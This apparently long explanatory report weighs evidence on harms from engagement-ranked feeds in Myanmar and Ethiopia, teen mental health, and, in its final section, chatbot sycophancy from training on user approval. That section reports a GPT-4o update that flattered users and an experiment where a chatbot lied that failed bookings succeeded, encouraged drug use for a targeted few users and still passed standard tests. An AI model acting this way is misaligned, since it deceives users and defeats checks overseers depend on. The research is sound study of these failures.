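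Amnesty took up that recommendation four years later, and concluded that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. It reasoned that the software promoted whatever held people's attention, that hateful posts do so, and that the software must therefore have promoted hateful posts. This inference is sensible, and experiments elsewhere have found that ranking by engagement gives angry posts extra reach. But we can't tell from the inference how much extra reach the army's posts got in Myanmar in 2017, which might have been 5 percent or 500 percent.

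Amnesty also relies on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. In one, from August 2019, an employee cites "compelling evidence" that features such as recommendations and "optimizing for engagement" help hate speech flourish. Another, from 2016, states that "[o]ur recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. Both are about Facebook as a whole, and the 2016 research drew on political groups in Germany. They show that Facebook's staff thought ranking spread hatred, and that the company had good reason to check whether it was doing so in Myanmar.

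One leaked document does concern Myanmar. In 2020 a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk notorious for preaching against Muslims, circulated on Facebook although the company had banned him two years earlier. Staff found that more than 70 percent of its views came from "chaining", in which the software suggests a video to somebody who has just watched a different one. Most of these viewers had not gone looking for Wirathu. Without the same figure for ordinary videos, we can't tell whether the software promoted this one more than others. The finding also covers only one video, which circulated three years after the massacres.

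Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" metric in January 2018, after most of the killing was over. The 2017 feed also favored posts that people reacted to, but with different weights, so the leaked complaints about the 2018 system are not evidence about the feed that people in Myanmar saw during the massacres.

The clearest example of a side effect is a small one. In 2014 activists in Myanmar started Panzagar, or "flower speech", a campaign against hate speech that Facebook supported with a set of free stickers. Users could reply to hateful posts with stickers that called for peace. But these replies were a form of comment, and Facebook's ranking software counted comments as a sign that people liked a post. According to an activist who had promoted the campaign, the stickers therefore made hateful posts more visible.

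The activists, the users and Facebook were all trying to reduce hatred, but the software spread it further because it counted replies without regard to what they meant. This account rests on what one activist told Amnesty, and no figures exist for how many posts the stickers affected or how much further those posts traveled. The mechanism is believable because engagement ranking works this way, but the episode should not be treated as a measurable part of what happened in 2017.

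### The judgment of November 2026

The Gambia, a mostly Muslim country in West Africa, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019 for breaking the Genocide Convention. On November 19, 2026, the judges ruled nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The court had never before found a state responsible for committing that crime. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

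The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes only eight of its 646 paragraphs to the "Facebook military network", which the judges used to help establish what the army intended. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part. No one had produced an order to that effect, so the court had to infer the intent from the army's conduct, which it may do only if no other explanation is reasonable. The hate campaign was one piece of circumstantial evidence, along with discriminatory laws, the killing of children and the burning of Rohingya villages while neighboring ones were left untouched.

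The six dissenting judges accepted that the army had committed grave abuses. But they thought it might have meant to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively, either of which would be a reasonable explanation for the abuses other than genocide.

Evidence of intent is different from evidence of cause. A murderer's diary can prove that he planned the murder without having caused him to commit it. The court came closer to a causal claim when it found that the propaganda, together with Myanmar's history of discriminatory laws, "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But this finding is about the laws and the content of the army's posts, and does not cover how Facebook ranked content.

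The judges voted fourteen to one to reject a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide. Some posts encouraged violence, but the court was not satisfied that the people who wrote them had specifically intended to destroy the group or had directly called for its destruction. The ruling leaves open how many people the posts influenced.

The court can judge only states, so it did not rule on Meta. Both the company's critics and its defenders would be wrong to cite the judgment as a verdict on its algorithms. Solomon, a co-founder of the digital rights group Access Now, regards the court's inability to judge companies as a gap in the law that governments should fill.

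### What would have happened without the ranking

Myanmar's rulers persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook existed. A military operation in 1978 drove about 200,000 of them into Bangladesh, and another in 1991 and 1992 drove out about 250,000. A 1982 law denied most of them citizenship. In 2012, when very few people in Myanmar had internet access, fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine State killed about 200 people and forced about 140,000, most of them Rohingya, into camps.

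The army had already expelled a quarter of a million people without the help of a social network. It is less certain that it would have killed as many people in 2017 without Facebook, since the earlier expulsions, as far as anyone knows, did not involve massacres on that scale. The difference may have been the attacks by Rohingya militants, the army's wish to show its strength beside a newly elected civilian government, or a public that had spent three years reading claims of a Muslim takeover. Facebook plausibly contributed to the last of these.

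Soldiers did most of the killing, in organized units. Their officers could order them to surround a village whatever was in their news feeds, although soldiers who read every day that the villagers were animals may have obeyed more readily. Facebook could have influenced the civilians who joined in more than the soldiers, and the rest of the public most of all. Many people in Myanmar supported the operation or denied the atrocities, and the government might have stopped sooner if it had faced mass protests at home.

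How much Facebook's algorithms contributed depends on the alternative they are compared with. Without Facebook, people in Myanmar would have had fewer ways to spread rumors, though state newspapers and monks' sermons carried the same message. Proper moderation would have kept much of the army's network off Facebook. Only a comparison with the same Facebook using a chronological feed isolates the effect of ranking, and the outcome might not have been very different, given how often the army posted and how many followers it had. When researchers gave American users chronological feeds in 2020, the users saw less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources.

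Events also increased people's interest in posts, and would have done so in any feed. The researcher Raymond Serrato studied a Facebook group of 55,000 supporters of Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement, and found that reactions to its posts tripled around the militants' attacks of August 25. A ranking algorithm would have responded to the surge by showing the posts to more people, but Serrato's figures don't show how much of the increase came from the algorithm and how much from interest in the attacks.

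### The nearest causal evidence

No experiment could settle this, but the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz have studied whether social media causes violence against minorities in richer countries. In "Fanning the Flames of Hate" (2021), they examined 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over about two years. They measured hostility to refugees each week by counting posts about them on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party, and estimated how many people in each town used that page.

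In weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose most in the towns with the most users. This alone proves little, because those towns may have more people who hate refugees and react to the same news. So Müller and Schwarz looked at local internet outages, which happen for technical reasons. When a town lost its connection, the link between posts and attacks disappeared, even though the same people lived there. The link also weakened when a big event like a football championship distracted people. Posts on other subjects did not predict attacks on refugees.

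"From Hashtag to Hate Crime" (2023) found that after Donald Trump's first presidential campaign began, anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States rose more in counties where more people used Twitter. It relied on the same 2007 festival as the study of Twitter and Trump's vote share. Together the studies are good evidence that social media can turn existing hatred into violence.

The German outages are much weaker evidence about algorithms, because an outage cuts off the ranking, the posts, the private messages and the rest of the internet all at once. Germany also differs from Myanmar in that its attackers were private citizens whom the police were trying to catch, while in Myanmar the state carried out the attacks. Another paper, by Rafael Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, suggests that moderation matters. It found that after a German law obliged platforms to remove illegal hate speech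 quickly, attacks on refugees fell more in towns with many far-right Facebook users.

The closest measurement of propaganda's effect during a genocide comes from radio, which has no algorithm. In Rwanda in 1994, the station RTLM called on Hutus to kill Tutsis, but hills blocked its signal in some villages. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with and without reception and estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts caused about 10 percent of the participation in the violence. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, thinks radio mattered less than pressure from neighbors and local leaders. If RTLM, which read out the names of people to kill, caused only about a tenth of the participation, it would be surprising if Facebook's ranking of posts caused a larger share in Myanmar.

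### The lawsuits

In late 2021 Rohingya refugees sued Facebook in California for $150 billion. They argued that its algorithms had promoted the hatred behind the attacks on them, and that promoting it was Facebook's own conduct, not that of the people who wrote the posts. A federal judge dismissed the suit because they had filed it too late. An appeals court then ruled for Meta under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users publish. By mid-2026 the two women bringing the case had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposed the request.

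Lawyers announced a parallel claim in Britain in 2021. Refugee groups in Bangladesh have asked Meta for far less, a $1 million education project in the camps, and Meta refused. None of these efforts has produced a trial on the facts. That makes it harder to find out what the algorithm did, because a court could order Meta to produce its records of how many people saw the army's posts and why the software showed them.

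A case in Kenya may get further. It concerns Ethiopia, where the government fought forces from the Tigray region between 2020 and 2022. In the autumn of 2021, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of supporting the rebels, and some gave details of where he lived. On November 3, gunmen followed him home and killed him. His son, Abrham Meareg, had reported posts to Facebook and says the company did not act until his father was dead.

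In December 2022 he sued Meta in Nairobi, where its moderators for the region worked. His fellow claimants are Fisseha Tekle, a researcher who had documented the war for Amnesty, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization. They want a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims, more moderators, and changes to the algorithm so that it stops promoting incitement. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

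The link between the posts and the death is much more direct here than in Myanmar, since the posts named one man and he was killed within weeks. But the page that published some of the posts had about 50,000 followers, many of whom would have seen them without algorithmic ranking. The claimants will have to show that ranking brought the posts to people who would otherwise have missed them.

### How the case compares with the thresholds

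Facebook's ranking would need to have caused only a small share of the deaths in Myanmar to exceed California's threshold of 50. If it caused 1 percent of the killings, that would be 67 deaths on the lowest independent estimate and 240 on the highest. But the California law does not cover ordinary feeds, and the EU's Digital Services Act does not apply in Myanmar, although a similar risk within the EU would clearly count as systemic.

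The whole genocide was too small to count as catastrophic by the academic standard of 10 million deaths. The court's minimum death toll, 10,000, is the figure that Bostrom and Ćirković gave for a disaster that would not qualify. The standard counts deaths worldwide and gives no weight to the flight of more than 80 percent of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, which nearly emptied their homeland. The criteria of Hacker and colleagues capture more of this harm because they include irreversibility and harm to a group as a whole.

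The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was much larger. The highest widely cited estimate is about 600,000 deaths, many of them from hunger and lack of medical care. There is no evidence that social media feeds caused a tenth of those deaths, but even if they had, those 60,000 deaths would be less than 1 percent of the 10 million.

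## Have social media feeds damaged young people's mental health?

The other large accusation against social media is that it makes teenagers anxious and depressed. In August 2026 this accusation led Meta to agree to limit how Facebook and Instagram treat users under 18 and to pay American states up to $18 billion. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms do, and very few have tested how much of it comes from how feeds rank posts.

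### The rise in teenage depression

The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode rose from about 8 percent in 2010 to about 20 percent in 2021, according to the government's annual survey of drug use and health. The rate rose from 12 to 29 percent among girls and from about 4 to nearly 12 percent among boys. The survey changed its methods during the pandemic, so the comparison is rough, but girls' emergency hospital visits for self-harm also rose steeply.

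The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives the best-known explanation in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015, teenagers switched from basic phones to smartphones and moved much of their social life onto apps such as Instagram. He says that as a result they saw less of their friends, slept less, found it harder to concentrate and in some cases became addicted. He thinks girls suffered more because they spent more time on platforms full of pictures and compared themselves with what they saw.

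Haidt also thinks the harm is collective. A girl who deletes Instagram on her own misses her friends' conversations, so she may feel no better until they leave too. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found some support for this in a 2025 paper. American college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave.

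Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* and wrote that its central claim "is not supported by science". She thinks teenagers who are already unhappy use social media more, or differently, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did no harm. She points to other causes of distress, including poverty, violence, discrimination and the opioid epidemic, and worries that alarm about phones will distract people from these causes.

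In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, mostly in Britain and the United States. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link with low well-being, and wearing glasses had a stronger one. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that the 0.4 percent figure combined social media with television and computer games, and that the correlation for girls and social media alone was roughly 0.15 to 0.2. This is a fair correction, but neither correlation establishes whether the social media use or the unhappiness came first.

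Averages may also hide differences by age and sex. In 2022 Orben and colleagues found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly among girls aged around 11 to 13 and boys aged around 14 to 15.

The trend has recently become harder to explain by social media alone. By 2024 the share of American teenagers with a depressive episode had fallen to about 15 percent, even though teenagers were still using their phones.

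### People with and without social media

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in batches. In "Social Media and Mental Health" (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used these staggered dates as a natural experiment. They used a national survey of students' health to compare the change at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that were still waiting for it. This cancels out any fixed differences between colleges, and any trend that affected all students.

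Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which the economists estimated was about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Their evidence suggested that students felt worse because they compared themselves with their peers. Since everyone at a college got access to Facebook at about the same time, the estimate should include some of the collective harm that Haidt describes.

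But the best natural experiment on social media and young people's mental health mostly covers Facebook before it had a feed for an algorithm to rank. In 2004, the site was a collection of profile pages that students looked up one at a time. It launched its news feed in September 2006, after it had reached nearly all the colleges.

Other economists, Hunt Allcott and colleagues, paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). In 2025, Allcott and another team published a much larger experiment, on more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 election. People who left for six weeks scored higher on an index of emotional well-being than people who left for only one, by about 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. The Instagram gain came mainly from women under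 25, as Haidt would expect, but the Facebook gain came mainly from people over 35.

Everyone in these experiments knew whether they had left, so some may have felt better because they expected to. All the participants were adults, while Haidt worries most about children aged 11 to 15. Deactivating an account also removes everything on it, including the ranking, other people's vacation photos, the news and messages from friends.

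### Hiding the toxic posts

Ranking by engagement favors angry posts, which may be what damages young people's mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid posts and comments that readers were likely to find rude or disrespectful. The hidden posts left no gaps in the feed, and participants kept their accounts.

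After six weeks, the people with the cleaner feeds had worse symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations (margin of error about 0.05 to 0.25). Their symptoms were still worse six weeks later.

One comparison group lost a similar share of posts chosen at random, and its mental health did not change, so a disrupted feed does not explain the harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that the filter removed social contact as well as hostility, because friends' quarrels are part of social life and most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the reader's own side. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. The harm was about 0.2 SD among people who mainly used Facebook or X, and close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends.

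One of the results looks too large. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, but moving a whole bell curve by 0.15 SD would carry only about 6 percent of people over a cutoff, even at its most crowded point. Either the effect was concentrated among people near the cutoff or luck exaggerated it. The sample was also small and included no children. Even so, the experiment is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that ranking harms mental health by showing people too much hostility. (The less hostile feed that Piccardi and colleagues tested improved people's mood only briefly.)

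The table gives the main estimates. The studies used different measures, so small differences between them mean little.

| What changed | Who took part | Effect on mental health or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook arrived, 2004–2006 | American college students | 0.085 SD worse |
| People left Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | American adults | 0.09 SD better |
| People left Facebook for six weeks, 2020 | American adults | 0.06 SD better |
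| People left Instagram for six weeks, 2020 | American adults | 0.04 SD better |
| An extension hid toxic posts for six weeks | Adult desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit | 0.15 SD worse |

### What the ranking might add

None of these studies changed the ranking and left everything else alone. Two other findings suggest how ranking could matter.

One possible harm comes from the time teenagers spend scrolling. In a 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, adults given chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram than those who kept the default ranking. If late-night scrolling reduces teenagers' sleep, a ranking that keeps them scrolling could harm them whatever the posts contain.

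Another question is which posts reach which teenagers. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Instagram study of 1,149 teenagers, 223 of whom often felt bad about their bodies after using the app. Posts about body shape or disordered eating made up 10.5 percent of what those 223 saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. Meta's researchers warned that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers sought out the posts. Both could be true, because if a girl who dislikes her body pauses on a video about dieting, software that counts the pause as interest will show her another.

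A proper test would give some teenagers a ranked feed and others a chronological one, and measure depression months later. Meta is in a good position to run it.

### The trials of 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta within a day of each other in March 2026. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a "substantial factor" in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. YouTube had argued at the trial that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury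 verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay a $375 million penalty for misleading consumers about children's safety. On August 6 the judge in the same case ruled that Meta had also created a "public nuisance" and ordered it to pay a further $567 million, about three-quarters of it for mental health treatment. BSS's *Meta ordered to pay $567 mn in US* (2026) says the judge also limited under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal.

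California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey then took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. They were among 29 states that had sued together in 2023. On August 26, a week into the trial, Meta settled with those states and nearly all the others. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that only New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and that Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

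Most of the money, up to $17.1 billion, goes to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while Texas gets just over $1 billion under a separate deal, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The larger group is guaranteed $12.1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. The payments run over ten years, so even the combined maximum comes to about $1.8 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's revenue in 2025.

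For users under 18, California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these changes among others:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless someone changes the default;
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
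- the option of a feed that is not personalized.

If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The judge approved the deal the same day, but the Daily Journal reports that she worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents are unable or unwilling to supervise them.

The personalized feed remains the default. In *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026), the *Guardian* quotes Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook employee who became a critic of the company. He compared the time limit to letting people smoke as much as they can in two hours a day, which makes the cigarettes no safer. His criticism depends on the feed itself being harmful, which the research has not established. If the damage comes from lost sleep, a block at midnight is a sensible remedy.

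Individuals and school districts can still sue. Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026) reported more than 3,000 individual complaints against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in July. Another Los Angeles trial, involving two plaintiffs who blamed features such as endless scrolling, was due to begin in the autumn (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled on November 2 (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*). Kaley's case therefore remains the only one of these personal injury claims to have reached a jury.

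### What a verdict can prove

Under California law, a "substantial factor" is one that contributed more than trivially to the harm. It need not be the main cause, and only nine of the twelve jurors have to think it more likely than not that it contributed this much. The jury applied this test to one woman. Its verdict could be right about her without showing that social media harms the average young person, just as peanuts can kill a man with an allergy without being bad for the average person. But a condition with many causes can still have an app among them, so Meta went too far when it replied to the verdict that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

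The verdict is also poor evidence about ranking. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for users' posts, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which would also work with a chronological feed.

The New Mexico jury considered a different question. Much of that case concerned adults who preyed on children, and a company can mislead its customers about a product whether or not the product makes them depressed. The judge's later ruling is more relevant here because he found that teenagers are especially susceptible to features built to hold their attention, including algorithmic recommendations. But the ruling is still one judge's interpretation of evidence that researchers dispute.

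A settlement is weaker evidence than either. The states had sought $200 billion, and Meta had told the court that its liability might reach $1.4 trillion. Ignoring legal costs and the ten-year delay, paying $18 billion to avoid a $200 billion judgment makes sense for a company that sees a 9 percent chance of losing, so Meta could have settled even if it thought the science supported its case.

### What Meta knew

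The states accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use and then lying about the risks, but nobody has accused it of wanting teenagers to be depressed. If the states are right, the company intended the long hours of use, and the depression was a side effect.

A 2019 slide from Facebook's internal research, which Frances Haugen leaked two years later, stated that Instagram makes "body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The slide overstates the finding, because the figure covered only girls who already had such issues and relied on their own opinion of how Instagram affected them.

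In 2020, Meta asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings made public in November 2025. Meta then ended the project. It says the method was flawed because participants' expectations could have affected their answers. The objection is reasonable and applies equally to the academic experiments, but a company that took the result seriously would have run a better study.

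Massachusetts alleged that in 2020 Mark Zuckerberg rejected a proposal to ban cosmetic-surgery filters, saying users wanted them and he had seen no data showing harm. The 2026 settlement bans them for teenagers. The states also accused Adam Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, of publicly promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break even though very few of them used it, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

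Most of these claims come from the company's opponents, who chose which documents to quote. Even so, the claims make it hard to call any harm after about 2020 unforeseen. It looks more like harm that a company tolerates because preventing it would mean losing users.

### From a small effect to a large number

Suppose social media worsens the mental health of every American aged 12 to 17 by 0.085 standard deviations (SD), as much as Facebook's arrival did for college students. In 2010, 8 percent of this age group had a depressive episode. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the cutoff for an episode was 1.41 SD above the average, and a shift of 0.085 SD would raise the share above it from 8 to 9.3 percent. There are about 25 million Americans of that age, so roughly 335,000 more of them would have an episode, although the average teenager would hardly notice the difference.

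The actual rise of 12 points by 2021 amounted to about 3 million more people. On these assumptions, social media accounts for about a ninth of that rise, which is less than Haidt believes but not negligible.

The calculation assumes that 13-year-olds react to Instagram as 20-year-olds reacted to Facebook in 2005, that everyone's symptoms change by the same amount, and that social media had not already raised the 2010 figure. If younger teenagers are more vulnerable, or today's apps are more absorbing, the true number could be several times higher. The calculation also covers the whole effect of having social media, not just the effect of ranking. If ranking caused a tenth of that effect, which is only a guess, it would account for about 33,000 people.

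Harm on this scale easily counts as a systemic risk under the EU's Digital Services Act, but California's SB 53 would not cover it.

The relevant deaths for the academic thresholds are suicides. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, the suicide rate rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, which meant about 2,700 more deaths in 2021 than there would have been at the 2007 rate. Many countries have seen no such increase, but even if every country had, and social media had caused all of it, there would be about 80,000 extra deaths a year, which would take 125 years to reach 10 million.

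Grey and Segerie's threshold is about 800 million people affected. The world has about 1.3 billion people aged 10 to 19. If an extra 1.3 percent of them became depressed, that would be 17 million people, about 2 percent of the threshold.

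## Do chatbots trained to please their users do similar harm?

Developers train chatbots partly on whether people approve of the answers. They use approval as a proxy for real help, just as feeds use clicks as a proxy for interest. The best-known side effect is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with users' mistakes, praises their weak work and supports their bad decisions. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

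### How approval becomes flattery

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to score answers as the raters would. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores those answers highly and the chatbot learns to agree.

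Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. In an idealized version, training changes the probability of each answer as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to" and "strength" is how hard the developers push the chatbot towards high scores:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(strength × score)

Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Before this training, the chatbot agrees with him 20 percent of the time and corrects him 80 percent of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons. In the standard reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here the odds are 60 to 40, so each unit of strength multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table also shows the opposite case. (The numbers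 are invented.)

| Strength of training | Chance of flattery if 60% of raters prefer it | Chance of flattery if 60% prefer the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a near-certain habit in the chatbot. But it only strengthens tendencies the chatbot already has, so it can't make a chatbot agree if it would never have done so before training.

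Real raters do seem to have such a preference, though researchers disagree about its size. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a flattering answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, but the comparison favored flattery because each flattering answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45 percent of the time.

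Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, think raters only weakly prefer agreeable answers. In three collections of human comparisons, they found that most pairs of answers were equally agreeable. Where the answers differed, the more agreeable one won about 59 percent of the time in two collections and 52 percent in the third. In many of these cases the user was right, so agreeing was correct rather than flattering. However, 59 percent is almost the figure in the example above, and raters' reactions matter most when the user is wrong. When users made mistaken claims about moral and personal disputes, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Annotators from five countries, in a project designed to study diverse values, slightly favored the less agreeable one.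 A developer can therefore reduce flattery by choosing its raters carefully.

Reward models also favor flattery on some questions and correction on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased flattery on those questions and reduced it on the others.

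Companies also use AI judges in place of human raters, but this does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on 20 sets of rules like this wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on opposite rules. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce it.

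### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

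The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. The automated test results were good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The trial offered only weak reassurance, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, which were liable to reward the same flattery as the training had (an example of Goodhart's law). Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

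By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test models for flattery before releasing them and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time but had not made a test for it part of its release process. The company gave no figure for how much flattery increased or how many people it harmed, and a few days of bad advice to 500 million people could have done anything from very little damage to a great deal.

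### Learning whom to flatter

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested a more extreme case of training on users' ratings. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on these ratings.

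Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine. It also learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to identify the 2 percent from their descriptions and gave them harmful answers while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

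The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some cases, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

The simulated users approved of harmful answers because the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do the same. It also left out the other reward signals that companies use, one of which had been restraining flattery at OpenAI. But it does show that a chatbot can be safe on average and still be dangerous to a small share of its users, and two percent of 500 million weekly users would be 10 million people.

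### What flattery does to judgment

The best experiments on real people are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first compared 11 chatbot models with human advisers, and the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, but the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases. In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

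In three experiments, 2,405 Americans received either flattering or critical responses. About two-thirds imagined being in a dilemma that Reddit users had judged. The other 800 described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Effect of flattering responses, compared with critical ones | Imagined dilemmas | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
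| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people already had opinions, but a single conversation still changed how right they felt by about one point on a seven-point scale. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them. Participants also rated the flattering responses as better, and in the live chats they were 13 percent more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. A company that removes flattery may therefore lose users, the same problem Facebook faced when it suppressed objectionable posts.

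Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiments also measured only what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they later apologized.

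### A tiny rate and a huge number of users

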